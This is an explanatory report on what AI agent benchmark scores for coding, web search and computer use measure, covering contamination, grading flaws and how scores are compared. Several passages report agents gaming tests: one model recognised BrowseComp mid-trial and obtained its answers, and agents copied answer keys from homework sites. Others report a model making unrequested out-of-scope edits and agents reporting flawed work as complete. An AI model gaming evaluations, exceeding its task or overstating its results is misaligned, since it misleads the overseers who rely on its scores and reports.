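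To limit contamination, Deng and colleagues took the public tasks in SWE-bench Pro from projects whose licences discourage companies from using the code in commercial products. They bought other codebases from startups and kept them private. In September 2025, GPT-5 at high effort solved 41.8% of the public tasks and 15.7% of the startups' tasks. Business codebases may be harder to work in, but the gap could also arise because models had seen some of the public code. In early 2026, OpenAI found some contamination in SWE-bench Pro, although much less than in SWE-bench Verified.

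The company Datacurve wrote DeepSWE's 113 tasks from scratch. They are set in 91 real projects, but nobody has added the solutions to those projects, so a model can't have learned them there. Datacurve reports that the reference solutions average 668 lines. It also argues that DeepSWE separates leading models more clearly than older tests do. By September 2026 it no longer did so for the six models in OpenAI's launch table, which all scored between 67.4% and 74.1%.

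Terminal-Bench 4.0 separates the same six models much better. Its 66 tasks include physics simulations, computational biology, formal proofs and making code run faster on graphics chips. Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 73.8% on DeepSWE, nearly matching GPT-6 Astra, but scored 19.1% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, where Astra scored 57.9%. A model can therefore be among the best at changing existing projects and still be poor at other technical work that developers call coding. Differences in harness may explain some of the gap, and earlier versions of Terminal-Bench were sensitive to time limits and the machine's memory, but these seem unlikely to account for almost 39 percentage points.

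Safeguards can also affect a coding score. Claude Mythos 5.1, the less restricted version of Fable 5.1, scored 60.9% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, about 5 points higher than Fable 5.1.

*ProgramBench* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2026) gives the agent a working compiled program, which it can run but not read, along with the user documentation. The agent has to write new source code that behaves the same way. The 200 programs range from small utilities to the database SQLite and the video tool FFmpeg. To learn what a program does in an unusual case, the agent has to think of the case, run the original and look at the result. It can use any programming language and structure, because the hidden tests only compare the behaviour of the two programs.

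When Yang and colleagues published the benchmark in May 2026, none of the nine models they tested fully rebuilt a single program. Claude Opus 4.7 did best, passing at least 95% of the tests on 3% of the programs. Four months later, Anthropic reported that Fable 5.1 passed 87.6% of the hidden tests on average. This can't be compared with the original 0%, which is the share of programs fully rebuilt. Anthropic also removed the six-hour time limit and excluded 34 programs because the original versions failed too many of the tests. Yang and colleagues warn that even one failed test can point to a fundamental flaw, so a rebuilt program that passes 87.6% of its tests may still be unusable.

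FrontierSWE v2 consists of 34 much longer projects. In one, the agent must rewrite git, the standard tool for tracking changes to code, in the language Zig. In another, it must train a weather forecasting model. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierSWE (v2)*, the agent has up to 20 hours for each task and attempts it five times. The strongest models often use nearly all of that time. Each task is scored from 0 to 100%, so partial success counts. In September, Fable 5.1 scored above 80% in 38% of its trials and failed outright in 5%. Its average of 57% is therefore a poor predictor of how any one attempt will turn out.

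### When a correct change still fails

A change can pass every test and still be one the project's maintainers don't want, as METR (2026) found when maintainers reviewed 296 AI-written pull requests. FrontierCode tries to measure this difference. Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, built it with maintainers of 36 open-source projects, who spent more than 40 hours on each task. Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) explain in *Introducing FrontierCode* that the maintainers wrote two kinds of criteria for each task. "Blockers" are requirements a change must meet before a maintainer would merge it, and a change that fails any of them scores zero. The other criteria reward qualities such as readable code.

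In one task, the agent must create a function called `LOG_WARNING()` and use it for every warning that the program prints. For warnings of several lines, Claude Opus 4.8 consistently used the new function for the first line and printed the rest directly to the error output, as the old code had done. Users would see no difference, because both methods currently send text to the same place. But if someone later changed `LOG_WARNING()` to write to a file, the file would contain only the first line of each multi-line warning. The maintainer had made this a blocker, so the change failed.

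FrontierCode also checks whether a change stays within the scope of the task. The grader can limit which files the agent may alter and how many lines it may add, and it can have a language model judge whether the edits are in the right place. Because of this check, Fable 5.1 scored lower when it reasoned beyond medium effort, which is unusual. On the 150 tasks of FrontierCode 1.1 Extended, it scored highest at medium effort, with 63.6%, while its predecessor, Fable 5, kept improving as effort rose and reached 64.9% at xhigh.

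In the system card for Fable 5.1, Anthropic explains that the model's fixes kept getting more accurate at higher effort, but that it also made more changes nobody had asked for. For example, it might add a comment to a neighbouring file, edit documentation or create a new automated check when it could have reused an existing one. The grader counts any change outside the task's scope as a failure, even a helpful one.

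FrontierCode's rule is sensible. Lu and colleagues argue that a good pull request should change only what it needs to. A reviewer has to read and understand each extra edit and decide whether to keep it, and the project has to maintain any new automated check. An unrequested edit can also hide a mistake in code the reviewer did not expect to change. Someone who asks for one bug fix and receives five small improvements may well spend more time on the review than the improvements are worth.

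Anthropic's account shows that the score combines the ability to solve a problem with the restraint to do nothing else. It doesn't show that the grader made a mistake, since Anthropic agrees that the edits were outside the task. The combined score suits a team that wants to merge an agent's work with little editing. A programmer who will review and trim the change may care more about correctness, which improved with more effort.

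Restraint is also easier to change than ability. Anthropic found that an instruction to be brief reduced the unrequested edits, but its published scores come from runs without one. OpenAI instructed GPT-6 Astra to avoid "unrelated cleanup and unnecessary complexity". OpenAI says this wording resembles part of the instructions in its coding product and that it did not tune it for the test. Astra scored 64.5%, less than a point above Fable 5.1, so the instruction alone could account for its lead.

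Anthropic makes a similar but stronger complaint about DeepSWE. When it reviewed Fable 5.1's failed attempts, it found that the model had sometimes handled an ambiguous task more thoroughly than the reference solution did, for example by adding checks that reject invalid input with an error message. The hidden tests, often written with only the reference solution in mind, failed this code even though Anthropic considered it equally good or better.

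Epoch AI describes DeepSWE's tests as checking what a program does, not how its author wrote it. Such tests can still enforce a choice that the task left open. Suppose a task asks for a function that reads a date but doesn't specify what should happen if the date is blank. The reference solution returns nothing, while the agent's version reports an error. A test that feeds in a blank date and expects the reference solution's result is checking behaviour, but it would fail the agent's version even though the task didn't rule it out.

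Anthropic gives no count of these cases, so it is hard to tell how much they lowered Fable 5.1's score of 67.4%. Other models face the same tests, and the older Fable 5 scored 69.9%. The flaw could explain Fable 5.1's lower score only if Fable 5.1 adds such checks more often than other models do. Fable 5.1's behaviour on FrontierCode makes this plausible, but Anthropic would need to review the other models' failures in the same way to confirm it.

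FrontierCode also grades agents on requirements that the task does not mention, which was one of OpenAI's objections to SWE-bench Verified. The difference is whether a careful programmer could work out the requirement. An agent could not work out the name `get_annotation` from the issue or the codebase, but the purpose of `LOG_WARNING()` is a good reason to send the whole warning through it. Some cases will fall in between, and maintainers of different projects would probably judge them differently.

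### What the tests capture and what they leave out

Agentic coding tests are good at measuring whether an agent can navigate a large codebase. They also test diagnosis, because an issue usually describes a symptom and the agent has to find the cause. In the Django task, the symptom is an unnecessary query, and the cause is a missing check between two steps of a function.

Most of these benchmarks indirectly reward an agent for testing its own work, because doing so can reveal mistakes before the hidden tests are run. FrontierCode grades this directly by running the agent's tests on the original, broken code. The tests must fail there, because a test that passes on broken code hasn't detected the bug.

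The tests are much weaker at measuring how agents handle unclear requirements, partly because fair grading requires clear ones. The original SWE-bench included a task about a setting that had no effect in the machine-learning library scikit-learn. The user who reported it asked whether they had missed something. The maintainers decided to keep the setting for the time being but add a warning. The hidden test required their exact warning message, which an agent had almost no chance of guessing. OpenAI was right to treat such tasks as unfair. But deciding what to do about a vague complaint is an ordinary part of a programmer's job, and a benchmark no longer tests this skill if it drops these tasks or adds a list of requirements to them.

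Agentic coding tests rarely grade design directly. ProgramBench leaves every design decision to the agent, and Yang and colleagues found that models tended to put whole programs into a single file, unlike the human authors. This doesn't lower their scores, because the hidden tests check only behaviour. Poor structure would matter to anyone who later had to change the program, but the test ends when the agent submits its work. FrontierCode's maintainers do judge whether the code is easy to work with, but mostly for changes to projects that already have an overall design.

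Because their tests end early, the main benchmarks also measure little of maintenance, such as keeping a program working as its users' needs change. *SWE-Bench ProMax* covers one part of it, refactoring, in which a programmer reorganizes code without changing what it does. It found that current agents still have substantial difficulty with large refactoring jobs.

Nearly all of these tests leave out colleagues. The agent can't ask the person who reported the issue what they meant, and no reviewer sends the work back with comments. This can make a test harder than the real job, since a programmer could have settled the scikit-learn question by joining the discussion. It can also make the test easier, because the agent never has to persuade anyone that its change is a good idea.

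## What does an agentic search score measure?

An agentic search test gives a language model a search engine, a way to open web pages and a question that takes many searches to answer. The model has to form a query, read the results, revise the query, check sources against each other and decide when it has enough evidence to stop. This takes more than recalling the capital of Australia or reading the revenue from an annual report it has been given, because nobody has told the model where the answer is.

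A search agent usually doesn't change its environment, so the grader judges its answer, and sometimes the sources for it, much as in a chat test.

### Questions written backwards

BrowseComp, which OpenAI released in April 2025, was the standard search test until mid-2026. It has 1,266 questions with short answers. *LakeQA* (2026), a paper introducing a later benchmark, explains that the question writers worked backwards from a fact, adding clues until only that fact fitted them all. They then made sure that a few simple searches didn't reveal the answer and that leading models of the time couldn't find it. If another person could find the answer within ten minutes, the writers made the question harder.

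*Improving and Evaluating Open Deep Research Agents* (2025) reproduces one of the questions, which asks for a 1990s television series whose cast included an actor born in Tennessee, another who had immigrated from the Caribbean, and a third whose father had worked in law enforcement for more than 30 years.

An invented example shows why such questions are hard. Suppose the writer starts from an obscure novel called *The Salt Ledger*. Its author used to be a ship's radio operator, and the artist who painted its cover later designed a postage stamp for Malta. The question asks which novel of the 1980s fits this description. An agent might find it like this:

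1. It searches for novelists who worked as ship's radio operators. The results are mostly memoirs, plus a thriller writer whose books came out in the 1960s.
2. It sets that clue aside and searches for designers of Maltese stamps. A collectors' website lists 60 names.
3. It looks for book illustrators among them, and finds one who painted the covers of three novels in the 1980s.
4. It reads about the three authors. According to an obituary, one of them spent six years as a radio operator on cargo ships.
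5. It confirms that the stamp came after the cover, and that neither of the other authors worked at sea.
6. It stops searching and gives the title.

Someone who already has the title can check it in a few minutes. Finding the title by checking 3,000 novels at two minutes each would take 100 hours. Grading is easy too, because the grader only compares a short answer with the stored one.

With this method, the writer knows that *The Salt Ledger* fits the clues but can't easily prove that no other novel does. An agent that found a second match would lose the point. *EvoBrowseComp* (2026), a variant with 400 English and 400 Chinese questions, screens for such questions by having six models answer each one three times. If more than 80% of the 18 attempts give the same wrong answer, the developers assume that the question has several valid answers and discard it. This could also remove sound questions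 that most models get wrong in the same way.

### How people and models have scored

When OpenAI had people try BrowseComp without help from AI, they solved 29.2% of the questions and gave up on the others after two hours. On EvoBrowseComp, a variant, people solved 22% within the same limit. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026), another variant, used BrowseComp to screen the people hired to write its questions, who had to solve at least two questions out of ten to pass.

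When BrowseComp launched, GPT-4o with web browsing solved 1.9% of the questions, while Deep Research, OpenAI's agent for long searches, solved 51.5%. Two months later, the survey *Deep Research Agents* (2025) still described BrowseComp as one of the two most important unsolved tests for such agents. By July 2026, Claude Opus 5 had reached 90.8%.

Models still fail many harder search questions. *HyperBrowseComp* (October 2026) has 423 questions in several languages, and some of the questions involve images or other media. In runs of five models using their developers' own search tools, no model had a recorded correct answer to 244 of the questions.

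### Finding an answer or confirming a guess

An agent can give the right answer to a search question without having found it by searching. If it learned about *The Salt Ledger* in training, it can guess the title and then look up the obituary to confirm it, or skip the search altogether. Either way, it earns the same point as an agent that worked through the stamp designers. *RAVine* (2025) criticizes most search tests for grading the final answer and ignoring how the agent reached it.

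LiveBrowseComp measured how much memory contributes to BrowseComp scores by giving models the questions with all tools removed. It counted a question as solved if any of four attempts was correct (pass@4), which makes all the scores here higher than single-attempt scores would be. MiniMax M2.5 solved 44.5% of the questions from memory and 73.0% with search, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro solved 20.4% from memory and 69.8% with search. Search added 49 points to DeepSeek's score but only 29 to MiniMax's, a difference that their scores with search alone don't show.

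In a second experiment, the models searched a fixed set of documents from which the researchers had removed everything that supported the right answer. Six models averaged 6.2%, down from 26.1% when they had no documents at all. The researchers conclude that agents mostly use search to confirm their own guesses and get lost when they can't. But an agent would also lose points if it had a correct guess, found no support for it and declined to give it. Many users would prefer that to an unsupported answer, so the drop is not clear evidence of bad searching.

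The researchers also found that in more than half of the agents' queries, the key information first appeared in the model's own reasoning, not in a page it had retrieved. Experienced human researchers also start from hunches, so this isn't necessarily a fault. More worryingly, when the agents did retrieve a document supporting the answer, they used it within the next three rounds less than a third of the time.

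LiveBrowseComp itself provides better evidence that memory raises scores. Each of its 335 questions depends on an obscure fact published in the 90 days before the developers built the test. Without tools, every model scored below 2%. With search, models scored 25 to 40 points lower than on BrowseComp, although both tests took people about the same effort. The ranking of the models also changed. Some of what models remember about BrowseComp may come from leaked questions in their training data, but a model with broad general knowledge would have an advantage even without leaks.

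### Lists, records and reports

People often want more from a search than one obscure fact. Google DeepMind's DeepSearchQA requires complete lists as answers. Perplexity, which sells an AI search engine and a research agent, made DRACO and *WANDR* to test larger research jobs.

| Test | What the agent produces | What the grader checks |
|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp | One short fact | Whether it matches the stored answer |
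| DeepSearchQA | A complete list of answers | Which answers are right and which are missing |
| WANDR | A large set of records with cited web pages | Whether the cited pages support each record |
| DRACO | A research report | Whether it meets each criterion in a rubric written by experts |

Questions that ask for a list make it harder to decide when to stop searching. On BrowseComp, an agent can stop once it has an answer that fits every clue. But an agent that has found 12 companies meeting some condition can't tell from the list whether there is a thirteenth.

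A fair score for a list has to count both omissions and wrong entries. Suppose the full list has 20 companies and the agent names 16, of which 12 are right. Its *precision*, the share of its entries that are right, is 75%. Its *recall*, the share of the full list that it found, is 60%. Many tests combine the two in a measure called F1:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

Here F1 is about 67%. This agent would get zero under strict scoring because its list is not fully correct. F1 can therefore be high even when few answers are complete. On WideSearch, a test in which agents fill in whole tables, the best configuration that OpenRouter (2026) tested in August had an F1 of 84.0% for individual items. It used GPT-5.6 Sol at high effort with Perplexity's search engine and a budget of 25 search turns.

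WANDR works on a much larger scale. Its 500 tasks require 170,495 records in total, according to Video Highlight's *The Most Brutal AI Benchmark Ever Made*, or about 341 per task. One task concerns former heads of research at drug companies. According to Perplexity, the grader opens the pages that the agent cited, matches different names for the same person or company, removes duplicates and then judges the records. An agent that remembers a name still has to find a page that supports it, so memory helps less than it does on BrowseComp.

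In November 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 82.1% on WANDR, at its highest effort setting and with safeguards on. The table labels this a "relaxed score" without defining the term. It probably means the grader gave credit for partly correct work. Perplexity publishes a "soft" F1 and a stricter "hard" one, and Anthropic may have used the soft version or something more lenient. When Perplexity released the test, the best soft F1 was 0.36, from a system whose hard F1 was 0.13. Better models and tools could explain much of the rise since then, but so could more lenient scoring. It would be a mistake to read 82.1% as the share of tasks Fable 5.2 completed, or to compare it with Perplexity's figures.

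DRACO's 100 tasks come from difficult requests that people sent to Perplexity's research agent in autumn 2025, according to Harvard's D3 research institute. Its rubrics cover factual accuracy, breadth and depth of analysis, presentation and citations. A language model decides whether the report meets each criterion, and the score combines the results.

The DRACO paper reports that changing the judge can shift scores by 10 to 25 points, though the systems stay in the same order. Anthropic used Claude Opus 4.6 as the judge in its September 2026 tests because the original, Gemini 3 Pro, was no longer available. It warned that its scores couldn't be compared directly with the published ones. DRACO scores are therefore more useful for ranking systems under one judge than for deciding whether any of them is good enough to rely on.

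Rubrics also can't remove the disagreements that make reports hard to grade. Suppose a report compares subsidies for home heating in two countries. One expert might consider it incomplete without the income limits, while another might care more about the shortage of installers. They might also disagree about whether to trust a manufacturers' association for figures on running costs. A rubric adopts one set of answers to these questions, and a report may get no credit for an important point that the rubric leaves out.

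*DRBench Pro* (2026) gives separate scores for how many relevant topics a report covers and how deeply it covers them. On a sample of 24 cases, OpenAI's o3 Deep Research scored 47.5% for breadth and 57.8% for depth. A single overall score would not distinguish a report that omits topics from one that treats them all thinly.

Han, Kim and colleagues (2025), who built the DEER test of expert-level reports, warn that a model acting as judge may miss factual errors that only a specialist would notice. They argue that graders should verify claims throughout a report, which takes far more work than checking one short answer.

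### When the web changes or contains the answers

A coding test can give every agent an identical copy of a project, but the live web changes daily. Pages disappear, search engines change their rankings and facts go out of date. A film's total earnings, for example, may change within a week. LiveBrowseComp excludes such facts, along with league standings and music charts. This helps keep the stored answers correct, but two agents may still see different pages, and it may be impossible to repeat a run exactly. Developers can keep writing new questions, as EvoBrowseComp's do, but then scores from different editions aren't directly comparable.

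An agent may also find the test itself on the web during a trial, because people post benchmark questions on dataset sites, in forums and in research papers. In *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) classify leaks by how much they reveal. A search may turn up a site that hosts benchmarks, a page that contains the question or its source, or a page that gives both the question and the answer.

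Most of the tests used an agent called Tongyi Deep Research on medical questions. On the older exam set MedMCQA, it retrieved the answers to nearly a quarter of the questions, and it got more than 95% of those questions right. In one trial, it abandoned its own reasoning as soon as it saw the answer on a homework site. For 60 of 100 questions from another medical exam set, Gemini Deep Research also visited pages that contained both the question and the answer.

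Wang and colleagues estimate that leaks inflate scores by up to 4 percentage points, but the size of this effect is less certain than the existence of leaks. The estimate comes from 149 biology and chemistry questions in Humanity's Last Exam. The agent got 24.8% of all the questions right, but only 20.8% of those for which no suspicious site appeared in its search results. It retrieved an answer for only three of the 149 questions, which could have added at most about 2 points. The rest of the gap may exist because questions with and without suspicious sites in the results differ in difficulty. The method also flags pages on general platforms such as GitHub as suspicious, though many of them contain no information about the test.

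In 2026, Anthropic also found that one of its models had recognized during a trial that it was taking BrowseComp and had obtained answers to the test.

Developers try to prevent this by blocking certain sites. When Anthropic ran Humanity's Last Exam with web search for Claude Fable 5.1, its blocklist had more than 70 entries, including the dataset site Hugging Face and several copies of it, homework sites, web archives, a translation service and individual research papers. The agent could open only addresses that had already appeared in the conversation, such as search results and links on pages it had read. Another model, Claude Opus 5, then reviewed every transcript for retrieved answers, and Anthropic counted confirmed cases as wrong.

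Reviewing transcripts also helps, because no blocklist can anticipate every page where someone might post an answer. If a developer blocks too much, an agent may fail a question it could otherwise have answered, since web archives and GitHub also hold plenty of legitimate information. If two developers block different sites, their agents are taking slightly different tests.

### Searching a fixed collection

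Another remedy is to test agents without the live web. BrowseComp-Plus pairs questions from BrowseComp with a fixed collection of about 100,000 documents. People have labelled the documents that support each answer, and the collection also includes misleading documents that look relevant. *Deep Research Bench* (2025) similarly gives agents stored copies of web pages for research tasks.

With a fixed collection of documents, every agent searches the same material, whenever it is tested. Researchers can change the search engine while keeping the agent the same, or the reverse, to see which one improves the score. They can also check whether the agent retrieved the documents it needed. LiveBrowseComp used BrowseComp-Plus for its experiment with missing evidence because it is possible to remove every labelled document that supports an answer from a fixed collection, but not from the live web.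 Agents also can't look up answer keys posted online, as long as the developers keep them out of the collection.

A prepared collection is much easier to search than the web. The web has billions of pages, and many are out of date, copied from each other or written to sell something. Some show their information only after the user fills in a form or sets a filter. An agent searching a prepared collection rarely has to deal with any of this. It can also count on the answer being there, so the test is weak evidence of whether the agent would recognize that a question has no answer online.

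A fixed collection also doesn't stop a model from answering from memory, which becomes easier as the questions age. Developers could combine the two approaches by storing recent pages and writing new questions about them. Such a test would be repeatable, and it would be hard to answer from memory until developers trained new models on the same pages.

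## What does a computer use score measure?

A computer use test gives an agent the screen, mouse and keyboard of an ordinary computer. The agent sees a screenshot, clicks or types, and then sees the next screenshot. Working this way is usually slower than calling a purpose-built tool such as `book_reservation`, but it works in almost any program a person can use.

Artificial Analysis' *Browser-based office work for AI agents is solved* (2026) illustrates the process with a small spreadsheet of office supplies. The agent has to fill in the June total in cell C5 and save the file. A careful agent might do it like this:

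1. It looks at a screenshot and reads the three June figures: 130, 52 and 18.
2. It adds them up and gets 200.
3. It estimates where cell C5 is and clicks there, 210 pixels from the left edge and 237 from the top.
4. It types 200 and presses Enter.
5. It looks at a new screenshot to see whether the number is in the right cell and whether Excel has saved the file.
6. It ends the task. A program then opens the saved file and checks that C5 contains 200 and that the other cells haven't changed.

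A click one row too low would put the total in C6. Excel would show no error, so the agent could notice the mistake only from the next screenshot. The screen can also change between the screenshot and the click. In one booking task from OSWorld 2.0, a pop-up window keeps moving, so an agent may click where the window was a moment earlier.

### Finding a button and finishing a task

ScreenSpot-Pro tests only the third step. The model receives a high-resolution screenshot of professional software, such as Photoshop or Android Studio, and has to locate an icon or piece of text. The *ScreenSpot-Pro Leaderboard* lists 38 icons and 40 pieces of text from the code editor PyCharm alone. In September 2026, OpenAI reported scores of 92.7% for GPT-6 Astra, 87.3% for Claude Fable 5 and 76.9% for GPT-5.6 Sol, all without tools.

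Locating an item is only part of completing a task. In OpenAI's table, Fable 5 scored 10 points higher than Sol at locating items but 5 points lower on Agents' Last Exam, which tests agents on whole professional tasks. The comparison is rough because graphical software is the main tool in only 34% of the exam's public tasks.

Some tests also let the agent read the *accessibility tree*, a description of the screen that lists buttons, text fields and labels by name. Software for blind people reads it aloud. The agent can then pick "Save" from a list instead of judging the button's position, and it won't mistake a blurry 130 for 180. This makes the test measure planning more than vision. This help isn't always available outside a test. Excel for the web, for example, draws much of its interface as a picture, so an agent can't read the grid from the page's source.

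### How a script checks a computer

WebArena, released in 2023, was an early test of complete tasks on the web. It runs its own working copies of several kinds of website, including a shop, a forum and a site for sharing code. In some tasks the agent has to find information, and the grader compares its answer with a stored one. In others it has to change something on a site, such as by adding a forum post, and a program checks whether the change was made. Because the testers control the sites, they can reset them before every trial.

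OSWorld, which XLANG Lab at the University of Hong Kong released in April 2024, tests agents on a full Linux desktop with programs for documents, spreadsheets, images, email and browsing. It has 369 tasks. In a typical one, the agent must duplicate the last two slides of an open presentation. The agent works in a virtual machine, a simulated computer that testers can restore to the same starting state. When the agent finishes, a script checks whether the files and settings match the required result, however the agent produced it. About 8% of the tasks are impossible, and the agent passes those by recognizing this. In the original study, people completed about 72% of the tasks and the best agents about 12%.

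It is hard to write a script that accepts every good result and rejects every bad one. Epoch AI inspected all the tasks and found serious errors in about 10% of them. In one, the user complains that the cells of a spreadsheet are too big to click on. The script checks only that the agent has zoomed out, so it would accept a zoom level of 10%, which would make the spreadsheet useless. In another, the user asks for a rental car from the 10th to the 11th of next month. The script also requires pick-up and return at noon, which the user never mentioned.

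Another weakness is that about 10% of the tasks rely on live websites. In one, the agent must find the cheapest hotel in New York for next weekend. The grading script checks for items at exact positions in TripAdvisor's code, so a redesign of the site could make the task impossible to pass. In July 2025, XLANG Lab released a revised version, OSWorld-Verified, after addressing more than 300 problems. Epoch AI found that about 10% of the instructions had changed again since then. An agent's score could therefore rise because the test had become fairer, even if the agent had not improved.

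By August 2026, Claude Fable 5 had reached 86.0% on OSWorld-Verified in a single run, according to Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026). But most OSWorld tasks are small. Half, such as filling the background of an open image with green, need no more than about six actions, and the median task took people about two minutes. A high score shows that an agent can do small jobs in common programs, but an office worker's job requires much more.

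### Longer workflows

XLANG Lab and its collaborators launched OSWorld 2.0 on 26 June 2026 to test longer tasks. Its 108 workflows take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours, roughly 48 times as long as tasks in the original OSWorld. Claude Opus 4.7 at maximum effort made an average of 318 tool calls per workflow. The developers built 31 websites for the test, including an email service, a bank and a team chat, to avoid the problems of live sites. In some tasks the records conflict or something is missing, and the agent has to ask a simulated user.

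Tasks are graded on checkpoints, with an average of 27 per task. A checkpoint might require an expense claim to have the right account code or an attached receipt. Grading depends only on the final state, so agents can work in any order. Programs do most of the grading, while language models judge things such as whether an email suits its purpose. Those judgments account for 11.5% of the total score.

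The best configuration at launch, Claude Opus 4.8 at maximum effort, completed 20.6% of the workflows in full. It had a limit of 500 steps and could take several actions in each. Models did much worse on longer tasks, as one would expect if errors accumulate. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 completed between 20% and 24% of the tasks that take people less than 45 minutes, but no model in the comparison completed any task that takes people more than 163 minutes.

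According to *OSWorld 2.0*, these failures happened because agents forgot constraints, missed messages that arrived while they were working, guessed when they should have asked the user, and skipped the final check. Trouble with clicking or coding played little part. A low score on this benchmark is therefore better evidence that an agent can't keep track of a long job than that it can't operate a screen.

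### Two scores from the same runs

In September 2026, Anthropic reported two scores for Claude Fable 5.1 on OSWorld 2.0, both from the same five runs. The *partial score*, 77.9%, averages the credit that the agent earned on each task. The *strict score*, 41.7%, counts only tasks where it passed every checkpoint.

Suppose an expense claim task has 20 equally weighted checkpoints, and the agent passes 19 but enters the wrong total. For this task, its partial score is 95% and its strict score is zero.

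The two scores can be used together to calculate how far the agent got, on average, when it failed. A completed trial earns full credit, so the 41.7% of trials that Fable 5.1 completed contributed 41.7 points to its partial score. The other 58.3% of trials contributed the remaining 36.2 points, so they must have earned an average of 62% each (36.2 / 58.3). The same calculation for Opus 4.8 at launch, with a partial score of 54.8%, gives 43%. Both the share of trials completed and the average credit for unfinished ones seem to have risen, although the tasks changed somewhat between the two tests.

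The strict score is also much higher than it would be if failures were spread evenly. An agent with an independent 77.9% chance of passing each of 27 checkpoints would complete about 0.1% of tasks, so Fable 5.1's failures were clearly concentrated in certain trials.

The strict score is more useful to someone who wants to hand over a task and not look at it again. A claim with the wrong total may be worse than no claim, because someone has to find the error. The partial score is better for comparing agents that rarely finish anything, but it can hide important differences. At launch, when both could take several actions per step, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 had nearly equal partial scores of 49.5% and 48.9%, but Opus 4.7 completed 18.2% of the tasks and GPT-5.5 completed 13.0%.

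### Why one model has several scores

Claude Opus 5 has a partial score of 75.4% in Anthropic's system card and 70.2% in OpenAI's launch table. Both documents are from September 2026, but the companies used different tests.

| Published by | Version and tasks | Model | Partial | Strict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark's developers, June 2026 | 2.0, June release | Claude Opus 4.8 | 54.8% | 20.6% |
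| Anthropic, September 2026 | 2.0, August release with later fixes | Claude Fable 5.1 | 77.9% | 41.7% |
| Anthropic, September 2026 | 2.0, August release with later fixes | Claude Opus 5 | 75.4% | 39.6% |
| OpenAI, September 2026 | 2.0, August release, offline tasks | GPT-6 Astra | 72.6% | Not given |
| OpenAI, September 2026 | 2.0, August release, offline tasks | Claude Opus 5 | 70.2% | Not given |
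| Anthropic, November 2026 | 2.1, offline tasks | Claude Fable 5.2 | 89.3% | Not given |
| Anthropic, November 2026 | 2.1, offline tasks | Claude Fable 5.1 | 83.5% | Not given |

OpenAI used only the tasks that work without internet access, and took the Claude score from the benchmark's official leaderboard. Anthropic included corrections that the benchmark's developers had made after the August release, as well as fixes to task setup and grading scripts that Anthropic had reported to the developers. Nobody has published a score that separates the effect of the different tasks from that of the fixes.

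Anthropic's fixes may well be correct. Still, a company that studies its own model's failures is more likely to notice errors that lower that model's score than errors that lower a competitor's. The difference between Opus 5's two reported scores is large enough to change the ranking. Astra leads Opus 5 by 2.4 points in OpenAI's table, but Opus 5 leads by 2.8 if its score is taken from Anthropic's card.

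In November, Anthropic reported a score of 89.3% for Fable 5.2 on OSWorld 2.1, which isn't directly comparable with scores on OSWorld 2.0. Fable 5.1 scored 77.9% on Anthropic's version of OSWorld 2.0 and 83.5% on the offline tasks of OSWorld 2.1. Comparing 77.9% with 89.3% would therefore make the progress from Fable 5.1 to Fable 5.2 look about twice as large as the 5.8-point gain on OSWorld 2.1. The 89.3% also includes credit for partly completed tasks, so it doesn't mean that Fable 5.2 finished nine tasks in ten.

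### Office work from screenshots alone

In December 2026, Artificial Analysis published results from a test it had built as a new benchmark but found too easy for the best models. In its 52 main tasks, an agent edits files in the web versions of Excel, Word and PowerPoint. The agent can take screenshots, click, type and scroll, but it can't open the files or read their text directly. A program checks each saved file item by item and gives partial credit.

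GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Terra and Claude Opus 5.5 all scored 98% at maximum effort, and GPT-6.1 Sol scored 97%. Most of the points they lost were on two tasks that involve following a drawn line. On the other 50, Opus 5.5 scored 100% and the other three at least 99.5%. Artificial Analysis tried several ways of making the tasks harder, such as removing shortcuts and revising tasks until a model failed. None produced fair tasks that separated the best models on browser use. This is stronger evidence than the scores alone, because the testers were looking for weaknesses and had good reason to want to find them.

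Misreading the screen caused between 48% and 100% of the lost points for each of the seven models that Artificial Analysis examined in detail. Errors in clicking, typing or saving were a smaller problem, and Terra, Opus 5.5, Sol and two other models lost no points through them. Trying again often didn't help, since models tended to fail repeatedly on the same items.

The agents also rarely warned the user that something might be wrong. Their instructions were to finish once they believed the work was complete. Of the 400 finished attempts that lost points, 349 (87%) ended with a report that said the work was done and named no limitation. The 400 exclude attempts with perfect scores, so 87% is not the share of all reports that were false. These reports also don't show that the agents were hiding anything, because an agent that reads 130 as 180 will usually treat its own total as correct.

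Artificial Analysis then ran the same tasks without the browser, giving the models the files and a tool for running code. The top models scored 2 to 3 points higher, and each attempt cost between a third and a half as much. Opus 5.5 cost $0.94 per attempt with code and $2.90 in the browser, while Terra cost $0.087 with code and $0.17 in the browser. On a separate set of 25 long banking tasks, using code cut Terra's costs by about 80%.

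### Where agents go wrong on the way

The office test checks the agent's finished file, so its scores can't show how much effort the agent wasted. *OSWorld-Pro* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examines what agents do at each step. It divides 305 tasks into 2,814 subgoals, and an agent has to complete a task's earlier subgoals before it can attempt the later ones. To build and check the test, people labelled the steps of recorded trials more than 67,000 times, noting which subgoal each step was aimed at and whether it made progress.

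People would be too slow and expensive to grade every new agent this way, so a language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, grades the record of each trial. Its judgments of whether the agent had completed a subgoal matched the human labels in 94.1% of cases, nearly as often as a second person's did (95.6%). It was much less reliable at judging whether a single step had made progress, so the figures below for individual clicks are less certain than the overall scores.

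Claude Opus 4.8 had the best overall score in September 2026, completing every feasible subgoal in 77.7% of the tasks. It made progress with 92.5% of its clicks, compared with 39.0% for MiniMax M3, which sometimes missed basic targets such as the button that closes a window. Dragging was harder for almost every model. Opus 4.8 made progress with 74.3% of its drags and pointer movements, compared with 41.0% for its predecessor, Opus 4.7.

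A test that checks only the final state would miss some wasted steps. In one trial, Claude Opus 5 took 59 steps in a row that were unrelated to its goal, but still completed all the subgoals. Models also differed in how quickly they gave up on impossible subgoals, such as choosing a menu option that doesn't exist. Opus 5 took an average of 9.5 steps on an impossible subgoal, while Claude Sonnet 5 took 39.8.

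The results also show that partial and strict scoring can rank models in opposite orders. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 93.1% of the feasible subgoals but only 74.8% of the tasks in full. Opus 4.8 completed fewer subgoals, 86.7%, but more whole tasks, because its failures were concentrated in fewer tasks.

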